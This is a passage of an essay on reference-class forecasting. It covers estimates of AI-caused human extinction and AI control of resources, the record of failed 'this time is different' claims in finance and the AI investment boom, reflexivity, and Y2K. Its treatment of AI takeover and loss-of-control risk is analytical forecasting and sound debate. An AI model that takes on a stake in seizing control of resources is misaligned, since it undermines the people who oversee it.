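| AI systems so far | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0 to 0.104% | 0.07% | 0.14% |

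A geometric mean gives very small estimates more influence than an arithmetic mean does, because it multiplies the estimates instead of adding them. The arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%, and the geometric mean is 1%.

Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the first class, because worried people often compare us to the animals that met the first humans. About half of megafauna (very large animal) species died out around the time people arrived. But other great apes are also intelligent, and he knew of none that had driven anything to extinction. Dividing the 50% by the eight living great ape species gives about 6%, and dividing it by the roughly 450 primate species gives 0.1%. He also included mammals that people introduced to islands, where each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

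This class has the most interesting cases, but deciding whether other primates count can change the answer by a factor of 450 while adding no evidence about AI. Freitas-Groff cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Carlsmith offered this as a problem for the idea that power follows from intelligence. It could also be a reason to exclude other primates, if intelligence brings such power only above some threshold. Humans would then be the only relevant member of the class, and comparing AI with them would be an analogy.

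The second class consists of dangers such as asteroids, supernovae, pandemics and biological weapons, for which researchers have some data. Freitas-Groff thinks the figures from this class are probably too low for AI, because killing everyone by accident is difficult and an AI system that pursued goals might do it on purpose.

For the third class, he picked out, from a list of historic inventions, those that might have seemed to threaten extinction. None of them caused it, but that doesn't make the risk zero. He started from a standard statistical assumption for an unknown proportion. If n such inventions have caused no extinction, the estimated chance that the next one will is 1/(2 + 2n). Nine broad categories of invention give 5%, and about 80 separate inventions give 0.6%. The formula gives 50% with no inventions, so the starting assumption has a large effect on the result. He suggests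 treating these figures as upper bounds.

Our survival so far is weak evidence that past inventions carried a low risk of extinction. If each of nine categories of invention had carried a 40% risk, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.6 to the ninth power, or about 1%. But anyone alive to compile a list of past inventions will find no human extinctions on it, however high the risk was.

Freitas-Groff found the last two classes the least informative. The 58.5% for product defects is the share of car models that makers recalled within 50 years, and few of those faults resemble an AI that kills everyone. For existing AI systems, he had at most a few dozen deadly incidents, and none of the curves he fitted to them passed a test of fit. The geometric mean for this class is higher than its highest estimate, which is impossible for an average, so there must be an error.

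He used a sixth class, organisations, to estimate how much of the world AI might come to control. Companies and governments are in a sense more capable than any one person, and they control a large share of human resources. In the United States, for example, government spending is about 44% of GDP. His mean for this class is 20%. Across all the classes that bear on control, the prior ranged from 5% to 60% of human resources, much higher than the prior for extinction.

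His overall prior for AI-caused human extinction by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The arithmetic mean across classes is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.03%, so the choice of average changes the answer more than a hundredfold. Many of the figures also cover the first 50 years after superhuman AI exists, so using them for 2070 assumes that it arrives almost at once. Someone who expects it in 2050 should lower them.

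Freitas-Groff admits that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large", but he thinks the exercise is still informative because some classes are more plausible than others, and people can see which ones they have to rely on to get a very high or very low figure. Only the megafauna give a probability of extinction well above 50%, so a person who is 90% sure of doom needs a reason to ignore nearly every other class. The classes also don't support the view that the risk is too small to consider. That seems a fair reading of the numbers, as long as nobody treats 3.75% as a measurement.

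### The case that no class is usable

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, think that estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI shouldn't influence governments at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to use the record of similar cases, as car insurers do, another is to calculate it from a theory that both sides accept, and the third is to ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

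Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimating risk from similar past cases fails for extinction from AI because it is "an event like no other", though they add that this is a matter of degree, with coin tosses at one end of a spectrum. Insurers' estimates of accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data they use, which is good enough for them. Political events such as a Greek exit from the euro are much further from coin tosses, and extinction from AI is further still. Narayanan and Kapoor consider past animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, and say that none of them is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

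The second method works for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. There is no comparable theory for AI.

The remaining option is to rely on forecasters' judgment. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor show that the superforecasters' records can't settle which estimate to trust. If one forecaster always knows and reports the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first scores better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. So a good record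 on elections and wars doesn't show whether a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

This is a strong argument against treating anyone's estimate, low or high, as established. Narayanan and Kapoor still say they would trust the superforecasters if they had to choose between the two groups, because past research found that trained forecasters do better than experts on the subject. But that research can't show who is better at forecasting rare events, for the reason they have just given.

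The claim that the classes tell us nothing goes too far. If similarity is a matter of degree, a class whose cases are only partly similar can still be somewhat useful. Animal extinctions, for example, are no evidence about whether anyone will build superhuman AI, but they are weak evidence about what can happen to other species when a far more capable one appears.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk, and choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible. They set aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want to limit others' freedom have the burden of proof. A reader replied in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also do good if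 the risk turns out to be high. The reader is right, because the burden of proof is a reason for governments to leave people alone by default, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

### Choosing a class honestly

The first rule for forecasting something new from a class of past cases is to choose the class, and decide what counts as a member, before looking at the outcomes. Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that people bias the result when they choose cases with the answer in mind.

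She should also list the members in plain terms. "Earlier growth modes" sounds like a class, but "brains, hunting, farming and industry" makes it easier to see how little they have in common. If the new case differs from the members much more than they differ from each other, the comparison is an analogy, and she should give it less weight.

A reference class also needs testing on cases with known outcomes. *contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, an earlier LessWrong discussion, proposes collecting data to see which rules for rejecting unusual claims work. For example, a sceptic who dismisses all predictions of a transformed world could check whether the same rule would have rejected predictions about steam power in 1750 or nuclear weapons in 1935. If so, the rule can't be used to separate real novelty from fantasy.

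The choice between reasonable reference classes hardly matters if they lead to similar estimates. But when the estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, as they do for AI, the forecaster should report the whole range, because an average would hide how much they differ.

It also helps to split the question into steps, because a class of past cases that is useless for one step may be of some use for another. Extinction from AI requires that people build a far more capable system, that they lose control of it, and that everyone then dies.

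A reference class can also suggest what to investigate. Freitas-Groff notes that humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of the megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. One explanation is that animals in the Old World had time to adapt as humans slowly became better hunters. If that is right, it matters a great deal whether AI becomes much more capable than us over decades or within a few months.

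## Financial crises and the record of failed novelty claims

Hanson wanted someone to collect past novelty claims and count how many came true. Nobody has done this for claims in general, but economists have come closer in finance, where records of prices and debts go back centuries and people often say "this time is different" shortly before a crash.

### What Reinhart and Rogoff counted

The best-known collection is *This Time is Different*, a paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff (2008), which they turned into a book a year later. The paper has data on government debt, inflation, currencies and banks in 66 countries that together produce about 90% of the world's output. Its earliest default is England's in the fourteenth century, though the data are most complete after 1800.

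Reinhart and Rogoff's *This Time Is Different* counts a government as in external default if it fails to pay what it owes foreign lenders or makes them accept a rescheduling, and it includes private debts that the government had guaranteed. It counts defaults on debt issued under the government's own law separately. By this definition the United States has never defaulted on its external debt, although the book treats its 1933 cut in the gold content of the dollar as a domestic default. A banking crisis starts when a run forces banks to close, merge or be taken over by the government. If there is no run, it starts when the failure or large-scale rescue of an important bank begins a string of similar failures or rescues.

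By this definition there were 127 external defaults between 1800 and 1945 and 169 between 1946 and 2006. They came in five waves. At the worst points of the 1820s to 1840s and the 1930s to 1950s, nearly half of all independent countries were in default. Spain has defaulted 13 times since the 1500s. Quiet periods of ten or twenty years were common, and a new wave followed every one of them.

Reinhart and Rogoff think that after a decade or two without a big default, investors and officials wrongly decide that the old rules no longer apply. They call this the "this time is different" syndrome. Their paper appeared in April 2008, after one such lull, and they warned readers not to take much comfort from it. In 2012, Greece made its lenders accept an enormous loss.

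Reinhart and Rogoff tested one novelty claim directly. In the 2000s, many governments in poorer countries began to borrow more at home and less abroad. Investment banks and the International Monetary Fund argued that this had greatly reduced the risk of default on foreign debt, and many observers thought the shift was unprecedented. But when Reinhart and Rogoff collected the old records, they found that domestic debt had made up more than half of government debt, on average, for most of the period since 1900. Countries had borrowed heavily at home and still defaulted on foreign debt, so the feature that supposedly made the 2000s different was present in the old cases too.

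### Four booms and the reasons people gave

The Minneapolis Fed's review of *This Time Is Different* finds the same pattern in all five episodes of the book's opening chapter. Some improvement in the economy or in government policy convinces people that a boom rests on solid foundations. The improvement is often real, which makes the claim persuasive.

In October 1929 Irving Fisher, the best-known American economist of the time, said that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". He thought that companies were merging into more efficient firms and doing more research, and that Prohibition had made their workers more productive. Some of this was right. Goetzmann (2015), *Bubble Investing*, cites evidence that shares in companies with valuable patents rose more than others in the 1920s, so investors had some idea of which innovations mattered. But they also assumed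 that boom-time profits would last. According to the investment firm GMO (2026), shares traded at 21 times earnings, then a record, when earnings were already unusually high. By the summer of 1932 the Dow Jones index had lost nearly 90% of its value.

In the 1970s, oil exporters deposited their dollars in Western banks, which lent them to governments in Latin America and elsewhere. Many of these governments had defaulted in the 1930s on bonds held by thousands of scattered investors, who had little ability to monitor a borrower. Bankers argued that this time a few large banks held the loans and had every reason to check how the money was spent. They also argued that high commodity prices would help the borrowers pay. Around 1980 the US central bank raised interest rates to fight inflation, and the interest on most of the loans rose with them. Then commodity prices fell, and in August 1982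 Mexico announced that it couldn't pay. Reinhart and Rogoff found that interest rates in the financial centres and commodity prices had played a major role in earlier debt crises too. The banks did hold the loans, but monitoring a borrower does little to protect against either cause.

The countries of East Asia looked safer. Before 1997 their governments ran careful budgets, their people saved a lot, their exchange rates were stable, and nobody remembered a financial crisis there. The danger came from private debt. Banks and companies in Thailand had borrowed dollars because they trusted the fixed exchange rate. When the government stopped defending it in July 1997, the baht lost more than half its value in about six months, which more than doubled the baht value of dollar debts owed by companies that earned baht. The belief that the region was safe was wrong about banks and currencies but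 roughly right about government default. The careful budgets did protect against that, and Reinhart and Rogoff's table still lists Thailand, South Korea and Malaysia as never having defaulted on external government debt.

Before 2007, securitisation was the main reason given for thinking that this time was different in the United States. Lenders pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the payments to investors around the world, so that no single bank would suffer much if some borrowers defaulted. Some claims were safer because their holders were paid first.

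Suppose a pool contains 100 mortgages, and investors in the safest claims lose money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If each borrower has a 5% chance of defaulting, independently of the others, the chance of a loss is less than one in ten million. Now suppose that in 19 years out of 20 only 3% of borrowers default, but in the other year house prices fall everywhere and 40% do. The average is still about 5%, but the safest claims now lose money about one year in 20.

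American house prices had not fallen nationwide since the 1930s, so recent data made the first calculation look reasonable. Then prices did fall nationwide, and it turned out that many banks had kept large amounts of these securities. The Minneapolis Fed's review also cites research by Atif Mian and Amir Sufi, who found that an increase in the supply of credit, driven by innovations such as securitisation, explains the housing boom better than real improvements in the economy do. If so, securitisation, which people had offered as a reason for safety, helped create the danger.

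### Counting the booms that didn't crash

The publisher of Reinhart and Rogoff's *This Time Is Different* (2009) says the book shows that the experts who used the phrase were definitively wrong. A history of crises can't show that, because it leaves out the booms that ended well.

Suppose people explained each of 200 big booms by saying that the old rules no longer applied, and 40 of those booms ended in crashes. A historian who studied only the crashes would find a failed novelty claim before every one, even though only 20% of the claims had failed. Reinhart and Rogoff's data include years without crises and countries that never defaulted, so we can use them to estimate how often governments default, but not how often novelty claims fail, because nobody recorded the claims that preceded the years without crises.

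The best substitute is to count booms. This assumes that most booms come with a novelty claim, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) examined how often booms in American industries' share prices ended in crashes. The title refers to Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. The study covered every industry since 1928 whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the overall market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude mere recoveries, it also required a rise of at least 50% over five years. It counted a crash if prices fell at least 40% from a peak within the next two years. Of the 40 booms it found, 21 crashed. In 31 other countries, 53 of 107 similar booms crashed.

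The chance of a crash rose with the size of the boom:

| Rise over the previous two years | US industries that crashed | Foreign sectors that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| All periods, boom or not | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

When share prices in an American industry doubled, the odds of a crash rose about sevenfold. That is a strong warning sign, but almost half of these booms did not crash. Health-care shares doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for three more years.

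How often the novelty claims failed depends on what they predicted. An investor who predicted only that there would be no crash within two years was right in 19 of 40 cases. One who predicted that prices would beat the return on safe government bonds by another 40% or more was right only 18% of the time in the United States and 26% elsewhere. On average, shares in the 40 industries were roughly flat over the following two years.

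Greenwood and colleagues also looked for features that distinguished the booms that crashed. Crashes were more likely if prices had become more volatile, companies had issued a lot of new shares, the price rise had accelerated, or newer companies' shares had risen more than older ones'. Fast sales growth didn't help identify which American booms would survive, though it had some predictive value abroad. This counts against the most common argument for treating a boom as an exception, that business is booming too. But the finding is weak because there are only 40 cases and some of them overlap, including four that are parts of the technology boom of the late 1990s.

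Goetzmann got much lower figures for whole national stock markets. His data cover 42 markets between 1900 and 2014, including some closed by war or revolution. Markets at least doubled in a calendar year 72 times. The market halved the next year in only three of those cases (Argentina, Austria and Poland), and it doubled again in six. Five years later, 15% of the markets were below half their level at the end of the boom, while 27% had at least doubled. He also counted 460 doublings over three years, a definition that includes the American booms of the 1920s and 1990s. Five years later, about 10% of these markets had halved, compared with 6% of all markets.

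The two studies are compatible. A national market contains many industries, and they seldom all collapse together. The studies also define a crash differently. Suppose an index stands at 100 after doubling, rises to 130 and then falls by 40%, to 78. Greenwood and colleagues would call this a crash, as would people who bought at 130, but Goetzmann wouldn't, because 78 is more than half of 100.

Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, repeated Greenwood and colleagues' industry study with data that go back to 1871. They obtained similar results but interpret them differently. Greenwood and colleagues found that only crashes become more likely after a boom, whereas Goetzmann and his co-authors found that both a crash and another boom become more likely, because booming industries are volatile. For the American market as a whole,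 they found only 65 monthly readings in 232 years at which prices had doubled over three years. Ten of these led to a complete reversal within five years and seven to another doubling, but the readings overlap, so each group may reflect only one or two historical events. They say that precise odds from so few cases "should be treated as anecdote, not evidence", a caution that applies to both optimists and pessimists.

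William Gildea counted a narrower class of booms, those that needed a physical build-out, such as British bicycle factories in the 1890s and American nuclear power stations in the 1970s. He studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 such booms (Warren and Gildea, 2026, *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*). About three in four ended in a bust, and the median fall in share prices was 58% within three years of the peak. The bust rate is sensitive to where he drew the line between a boom and ordinary growth, and technologies that grew quietly and made money may be easier to overlook than ones that ruined their investors. Even so, the rate is far above Goetzmann's 10%, so anyone who claims that a build-out boom will be different starts from much worse odds than someone who says it about a national stock market.

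### The argument over AI shares

AI is in a boom of the kind that Gildea counted. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026), a column on a paper by Stijn van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School, puts American spending on AI at an average of 3.6% of GDP from 2025 to 2032, compared with 2.2% for the railways between 1870 and 1890. Investors are nervous. One Friday in June, the S&P 500 fell by more than 2% although most of the shares in it rose. Axios' *The business of AI's 4 harsh realities* (2026) reports that this had last happened in April 2000, as the internet bubble collapsed. People who expect a better ending than in 2000 or 2007 point to several differences, some easier to check than others.

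The boldest claim is that AI will absorb every other technology, so the usual limits on what an industry can be worth don't apply. Devangshu Datta's Business Standard column *The familiar 'this time is different'* (2026) calls this "subsumption" and says nothing else makes sense of the prices, including the $2 trillion valuation that the AI company Anthropic is considering for its initial public offering. Datta doesn't say the claim is true, and nobody can check it yet. Even if it is true, today's companies may not get the profits. Krugman's *When the Chips Are Down* raises the possibility that competitors, especially Chinese ones, will take them by selling models that are almost as good for much less.

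A more modest claim is that the companies building the data centres, unlike the internet companies of 1999, can pay for them out of their own earnings. This is easy to check, and it was true until recently. Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle took 38% of their operating cash flow in 2020 and 69% in 2025. The companies' own forecasts put it at 113% in 2026, a shortfall of $93 billion. Alphabet and Microsoft still expect to spend slightly less than they take in, but the claimed difference from 1999 no longer holds for the five together. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, warn that the largest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment.

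High profits are not very reassuring either. GMO points out that earnings were also at a record when the American market peaked in March 2000, at 35 times earnings. Daily Maverick's *Take shelter! The wave of AI mania is about to break* (2026) argues that some of today's profits are also circular, because chipmakers invest in or lend to their own customers, who use the money to buy chips.

The claimed difference between the AI boom and 2007 is that losses would mostly fall on shareholders instead of bringing down banks. The distinction is sound. Cates, an economist at Haver Analytics, writes that bubbles have become crises when borrowing spread the losses through the economy. But companies are now borrowing a lot to pay for AI. The blog DSHR (2026) quotes the economist Torsten Slok's estimate that AI accounts for nearly half of all new investment-grade bonds, the ones that rating agencies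 consider relatively safe. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that publicly rated debt is only a small part of data-centre finance, and that much larger sums come from bank loans and private lenders, which disclose little. So outsiders can't tell who would bear the losses. That isn't evidence of another 2007, but it means they can't verify claims that the lenders are safe.

The best argument for the optimists is that AI already has paying customers. Warren and Gildea say that companies in past busts built ahead of demand, and estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres in service today. Daily Maverick's claim that the companies are building for demand that "does not exist" is therefore too strong. But the 143% leaves out data centres still under construction. Swedroe's *Risks to AI Capex from Overestimating Demand* adds that the big data-centre companies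 signed about $700 billion of new contracts in two quarters, much of it with OpenAI and Anthropic, which can pay only if investors keep funding them.

Gildea's figure gives odds of 3:1 in favour of a bust. For the customers to bring those odds down to even, revenue that covers costs would have to be three times as common among the booms that lasted as among those that went bust. That may be the case if the busts really did build ahead of demand, but it also depends on how many of the 50 or so survivors had enough customers at the same stage. The weak results for sales growth in the American industry study are a reason not to assume it.

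Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue must also grow by 64% a year, or about 2.7-fold by late 2028, to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. The companies could reduce that bill by cancelling chip orders, but large-scale cancellations would be a sign that the bust had started.

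## Why markets defeat novelty claims more often than machines do

If enough people believe that a boom is safe, they borrow and lend more freely, which can make the boom dangerous. The lift of an aeroplane's wing depends on its shape, area and angle, the speed of flight and the density of the air, so it stays the same whatever investors believe about aviation. This difference is the best reason to doubt that the poor record of novelty claims in finance is much evidence about novelty claims for machines.

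A market is a reflexive system, meaning its behaviour changes with what its participants believe about it. In *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, the investor George Soros (2014) explains the idea by comparing two statements. "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone thinks, but saying "I love you" can alter whether it is true, because the listener's response may change the speaker's feelings. Claims about markets often resemble the second statement, while claims about physics resemble the first. As Soros points out, inventing the aeroplane did not change the laws of aerodynamics.

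Forecasts about a reflexive system can cause their own success or failure. A false rumour that a sound bank is about to collapse can be self-fulfilling, because depositors who hear it may withdraw their money and cause the collapse. A radio forecast of a traffic jam can be self-defeating, because drivers who hear it may avoid the road and leave it clear. The claim that a boom is safe is often self-fulfilling for some years and then self-defeating.

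### How people use up their safety

Soros's simplest example is a property boom. Banks make credit cheaper, so buyers bid up house prices. Fewer borrowers default, presumably because anyone in trouble can sell the house and repay the loan. The banks conclude that their loans are safer and relax their standards, which lets more people borrow and pushes prices up again. They wrongly assume that house prices don't depend on how much banks lend. When lending stops growing, some owners have to sell, and prices fall just when debts are largest.

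Bad loans also get repaid while prices are rising, so a low default rate during a boom is weak evidence that the loans are good (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Soros describes bankers making the same mistake when they lent to Latin America in the 1970s. They judged a country by ratios such as debt to GDP, which they took to be objective. But more credit improved these ratios, and the improvement attracted more credit.

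The economist Hyman Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, argued that capitalist economies tend to become fragile in this way without any outside shock. He sorted borrowers into three groups. Suppose a company earns £100,000 a year:

- In hedge finance, it owes £80,000 a year in interest and repayments, and can pay all of it from earnings.
- In speculative finance, it has a £1 million loan at 9%. It can pay the £90,000 of interest but can't repay the loan, so it needs a new one when the old one falls due.
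- In Ponzi finance, it owes £120,000 a year in interest alone and has to borrow more, or sell something, to pay it.

Minsky thought that a long run of good years moves an economy from mostly hedge finance toward speculative and Ponzi finance. This makes sense, because in good years lenders are happy to renew loans, and a cautious company just grows more slowly than its rivals. He also saw bankers as "merchants of debt" who profit by inventing new kinds of it. If the central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation, and the rate on the £1 million loan goes from 9% to 12%, the speculative borrower becomes a Ponzi borrower. When many companies have to sell assets at once, prices collapse.

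Banks' own risk management can have the same effect. In *Liquidity and Leverage* (2008), the economists Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin start with a bank that has £100 million of securities, £90 million of debt and £10 million of its own money (equity). The bank wants to keep its assets at ten times its equity. If the securities gain 1%, equity rises to £11 million, so the bank borrows another £9 million to buy more. If their price fell, it would sell some to restore the ratio. The big Wall Street investment banks went further and let their ratio of assets to equity, called leverage, rise as their assets grew.

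In *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, Adrian and Shin (2014) link this to measured risk. Large American banks kept their equity roughly in line with their "value at risk", the loss they expected to exceed only, say, 1% of the time. Suppose our bank's risk model puts that loss at 10% of assets. With £10 million of equity, the bank can hold £100 million of assets. After several calm years the estimate falls to 5%, so the bank borrows £100 million more and holds £200 million.

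By its own estimate, the bank is as safe as before, with a 1% chance of losing all its equity. Even if the model is right that the world has become safer, the bank has cancelled the improvement by borrowing. If the calm was just luck and the true figure is still 10%, the bank is in much more danger. An 8% loss, which would once have cost it £8 million and left it standing, would now cost £16 million and bankrupt it.

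A much smaller loss could also do a lot of damage. If the assets fall by 2%, to £196 million, equity drops to £6 million. If the shock also pushes the model's figure back up to 10%, the bank can hold only £60 million of assets and has to sell the other £136 million. Other banks with similar models will be selling too. Adrian and Shin found that the measured risk of eight large banks stayed within a narrow band from 2001 to early 2007 and then shot up when the crisis came.

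Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested Minsky's idea on 60 countries, with up to 211 years of stock prices and 259 banking crises. The level of volatility (how much share prices move) did not predict crises, but long periods of unusually low volatility did, most strongly after five years. In the smaller sets of countries with suitable data, lending and bank leverage also grew after calm periods. Something else might cause both the calm and the lending, but this is good evidence that calm periods encourage borrowing that later leads to crises.

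### Patterns that break when people use them

The economist Robert Lucas applied similar reasoning to governments in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Suppose prices usually rise by 2% a year, and in years when they rose by 4%, output was 1% above its trend. A government might decide to keep inflation at 4% permanently to get the extra output. But in Lucas's account, companies produced more in those years because the price rises surprised them, and each partly mistook general inflation for higher demand for its own product. Once everyone expects 4%, output returns to its trend.

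The Lucas critique is that statistical models of an economy summarise people's decisions, and those decisions depend on the policies people expect. A change in policy therefore changes the pattern the government was relying on. Lucas thought this seldom mattered for forecasts a few months ahead but made such models useless for comparing long-run policies.

The critique can support a claim that this time is different, because changed rules can make old statistics a poor guide. But it doesn't imply that the change will be for the better. Minsky accepted that governments had made a collapse like that of 1929 to 1933 much less likely by standing ready to support banks and companies. He thought the same support might well cause more inflation.

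### Does the argument carry over to machines?

The argument for leaving financial crises out of the reference class for technology goes like this:

1. Novelty claims in markets fail mainly because people act on them.
2. A physical device works the same way whatever people believe about it.
3. So the main reason for failure in finance is missing when the claim is about what a device can do.
4. So the failure rate from finance is a poor guide to claims about devices.

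Nobody has measured how many of the failures reflexivity explains, so it may not be the main cause. Some had simpler causes. In Reinhart and Rogoff's account, investors forgot earlier defaults or didn't know that governments had borrowed heavily at home before and still defaulted. Engineers can be forgetful and optimistic too, so these causes may not explain why novelty claims fail more often in markets.

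Even if markets do defeat novelty claims more often than machines do, it doesn't follow that claims about machines usually succeed. Engineers' beliefs don't change how asphalt behaves, yet 60% of the roads in Flyvbjerg's data overran by more than 10%. Beliefs don't affect perpetual motion machines either, and all of them have failed. Someone who argues that the financial record doesn't apply to their claim still needs a relevant record of technologies, or a mechanism that others can check.

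Most claims about technology are also partly about people. Physics determines whether a wing produces lift, but safe flight also depends on people maintaining the aircraft. If an airline became so confident in its aircraft that it stopped inspecting them, more of them would crash.

Profits are reflexive too. Suppose an invention cuts the cost of delivering a parcel from £5 to £2. The first company to use it charges £4.50 and makes £2.50 on each parcel. Investors notice and fund ten competitors, and the price falls to £2.10. The invention worked as promised, but most of the gain went to customers. In a passage Soros quotes, the economist Frank Knight pointed out that there would be no profit or loss if everyone could foresee every change.

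Belief can help a technology advance, and Moore's law lasted for decades partly because the chip industry expected it to. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Chipmakers and their suppliers came to treat the trend as a schedule. They published shared roadmaps, and each company invested on the assumption that the others would be ready on time.

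Chipmakers also expected clock speeds, the rate at which a processor carries out its steps, to keep climbing, but speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips got too hot. Belief can attract research funding and help coordinate researchers, which affects how soon a device arrives, but it can't make an impossible device work.

### Warnings that prompt a response

In the 1990s, many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Some people predicted widespread breakdowns. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost of preparing at around $300 billion, and other estimates go up to $500 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

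In places that made the repairs, a quiet New Year was likely whether the repairs had worked or there had never been much danger, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin points out that this gave officials lopsided incentives. Those who paid for repairs could credit them for a quiet outcome, while those who argued for fixing problems as they came up risked blame if something broke.

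Places that did little are therefore better evidence. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and British and American critics thought the country was badly unprepared. But Quiggin reports that European countries that had done little were evidently unaffected, and that unprepared small businesses and schools had few or no problems. An article in The Conversation attributes this to suppliers sending software patches around the world, which protected people who hadn't prepared. Quiggin had already considered a similar argument, that countries like Italy could rely on resources and information developed by the United States. He thought it didn't fit the warnings that people had to check huge numbers of individual devices, and asked why, if it was true, Australia shouldn't have copied Italy.

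Quiggin's argument is stronger on the most alarming predictions. If failures in lifts, power stations and production lines had been about to spread through the economy, Italy should have had some. It is harder to say what would have happened to banks' and governments' old accounting systems without repairs, because the large organisations that relied on them mostly repaired them. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, scorns both the people who predicted disaster and those who later called the repairs a waste, which seems about right.

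"Nothing happened because we listened" can be a true explanation, but it is unfalsifiable if the speaker would say it whenever nothing happens. Someone giving a warning can avoid this by saying beforehand what will happen to people who ignore it.

### Which parts of the AI question are reflexive?

What a finished AI model can do, like the lift of a wing, mostly doesn't depend on what investors believe. If it can find a security flaw in a program, it can still do so after its maker's shares have crashed, so the record of financial booms is close to irrelevant to judging its abilities. The pace of progress depends more on investors' beliefs, which help decide how much computing power goes into the next model, so a crash could delay more capable systems and enthusiasm could bring them sooner.

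An AI model's choices may depend on what people predict about them, unlike the lift of a wing. Soros asks whether a computerised trading program might count as a "thinking participant", though he stresses that human thought is much richer. AI models have advanced since then, and they learn from text that includes people's predictions about AI, which could influence how they behave.

Investment in AI is reflexive, meaning that investors' beliefs affect the market they are trying to predict, so the financial record of "this time is different" claims applies to it in full. Someone can consistently believe that AI will transform the world and that the boom in AI shares will end badly.

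How people use AI is reflexive in Minsky's sense. If a company's AI system makes no serious mistakes for a year, managers may let it do more with less supervision, just as the bank borrowed more after calm years. The danger could then grow while the safety record looks perfect. A company may also adopt AI because it expects its rivals to.

Society's response to the risk is the most reflexive part. A warning about AI might lead to safety work that prevents a disaster, or it might convince governments that AI is powerful and start a race to build it. A disaster that affected everyone would also leave no other country to compare with. If people act on the warnings and nothing happens, nobody will be able to observe what would have happened otherwise.

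This is a good reason to state forecasts conditionally. Suppose an expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% if governments and companies take no further precautions and at 5% if they do, and thinks there is a two-thirds chance that they will. Her overall estimate is 10%. A sceptic who accepts both conditional estimates but is sure that people will take the precautions will say 5%. If everyone concludes from his forecast that precautions are unnecessary, the risk becomes 20%.

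## Causes that the past cases lacked

Stock-market booms often fail because of what people believe, but beliefs don't affect how a wing works, so the record of booms is a poor guide to aeroplanes. More generally, a base rate applies to a new case only if the causes that produced it are still at work and no strong new cause has joined them.

Suppose a courier's earlier parcels were slow because they waited for a weekly ferry, but the latest one went by plane. The plane is a causally relevant difference, meaning one that changes the chance of the outcome. A new logo on the courier's van would not change the chance of a delay, so the record of slow deliveries would still apply.

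The philosopher John Norton, in *A Material Theory of Induction*, applies this idea to all reasoning from observed cases to new ones. A chemist who finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth does, because bismuth is an element and samples of one element generally melt at the same temperature. The same reasoning fails for wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. The two arguments have the same form, and only the facts about bismuth and wax make one good and the other bad. Norton concludes that "all inductive inference is local," meaning that no universal rules govern it.

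This helps with choosing a reference class. About 8% of boys of European descent are red-green colour-blind. But if a boy's mother carries the gene on one of her two X chromosomes, his chance is 50%, because he inherits one of the two at random. The way the gene is inherited makes the sons of carriers the right class for him.

Knowing the causes helps decide whether a record applies, but not how much evidence to demand. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022), a reply to Norton, argues that the main disputes about induction are over standards and aims. Two engineers could agree about every cause that affects a bridge and still disagree about how sure they should be before opening it.

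Anyone can say that a new cause is at work, so a forecaster should set a base rate aside only if the claim meets four conditions:

- The speaker specifies the mechanism in enough detail for other people to check it.
- The mechanism was absent from the past cases, or much weaker in them.
- Someone has seen it operate somewhere.
- It acts on the outcome in question.

### The nuclear chain reaction

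For about a thousand years, every explosive was chemical, meaning that it got its energy from rearranging the bonds between atoms. Even the best chemical explosives release only about twice as much energy per kilogram as TNT. Anyone who used them as a reference class would have expected the next explosive to be slightly stronger than the last. In 1945 Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, told Harry Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said that he spoke as an expert in explosives.
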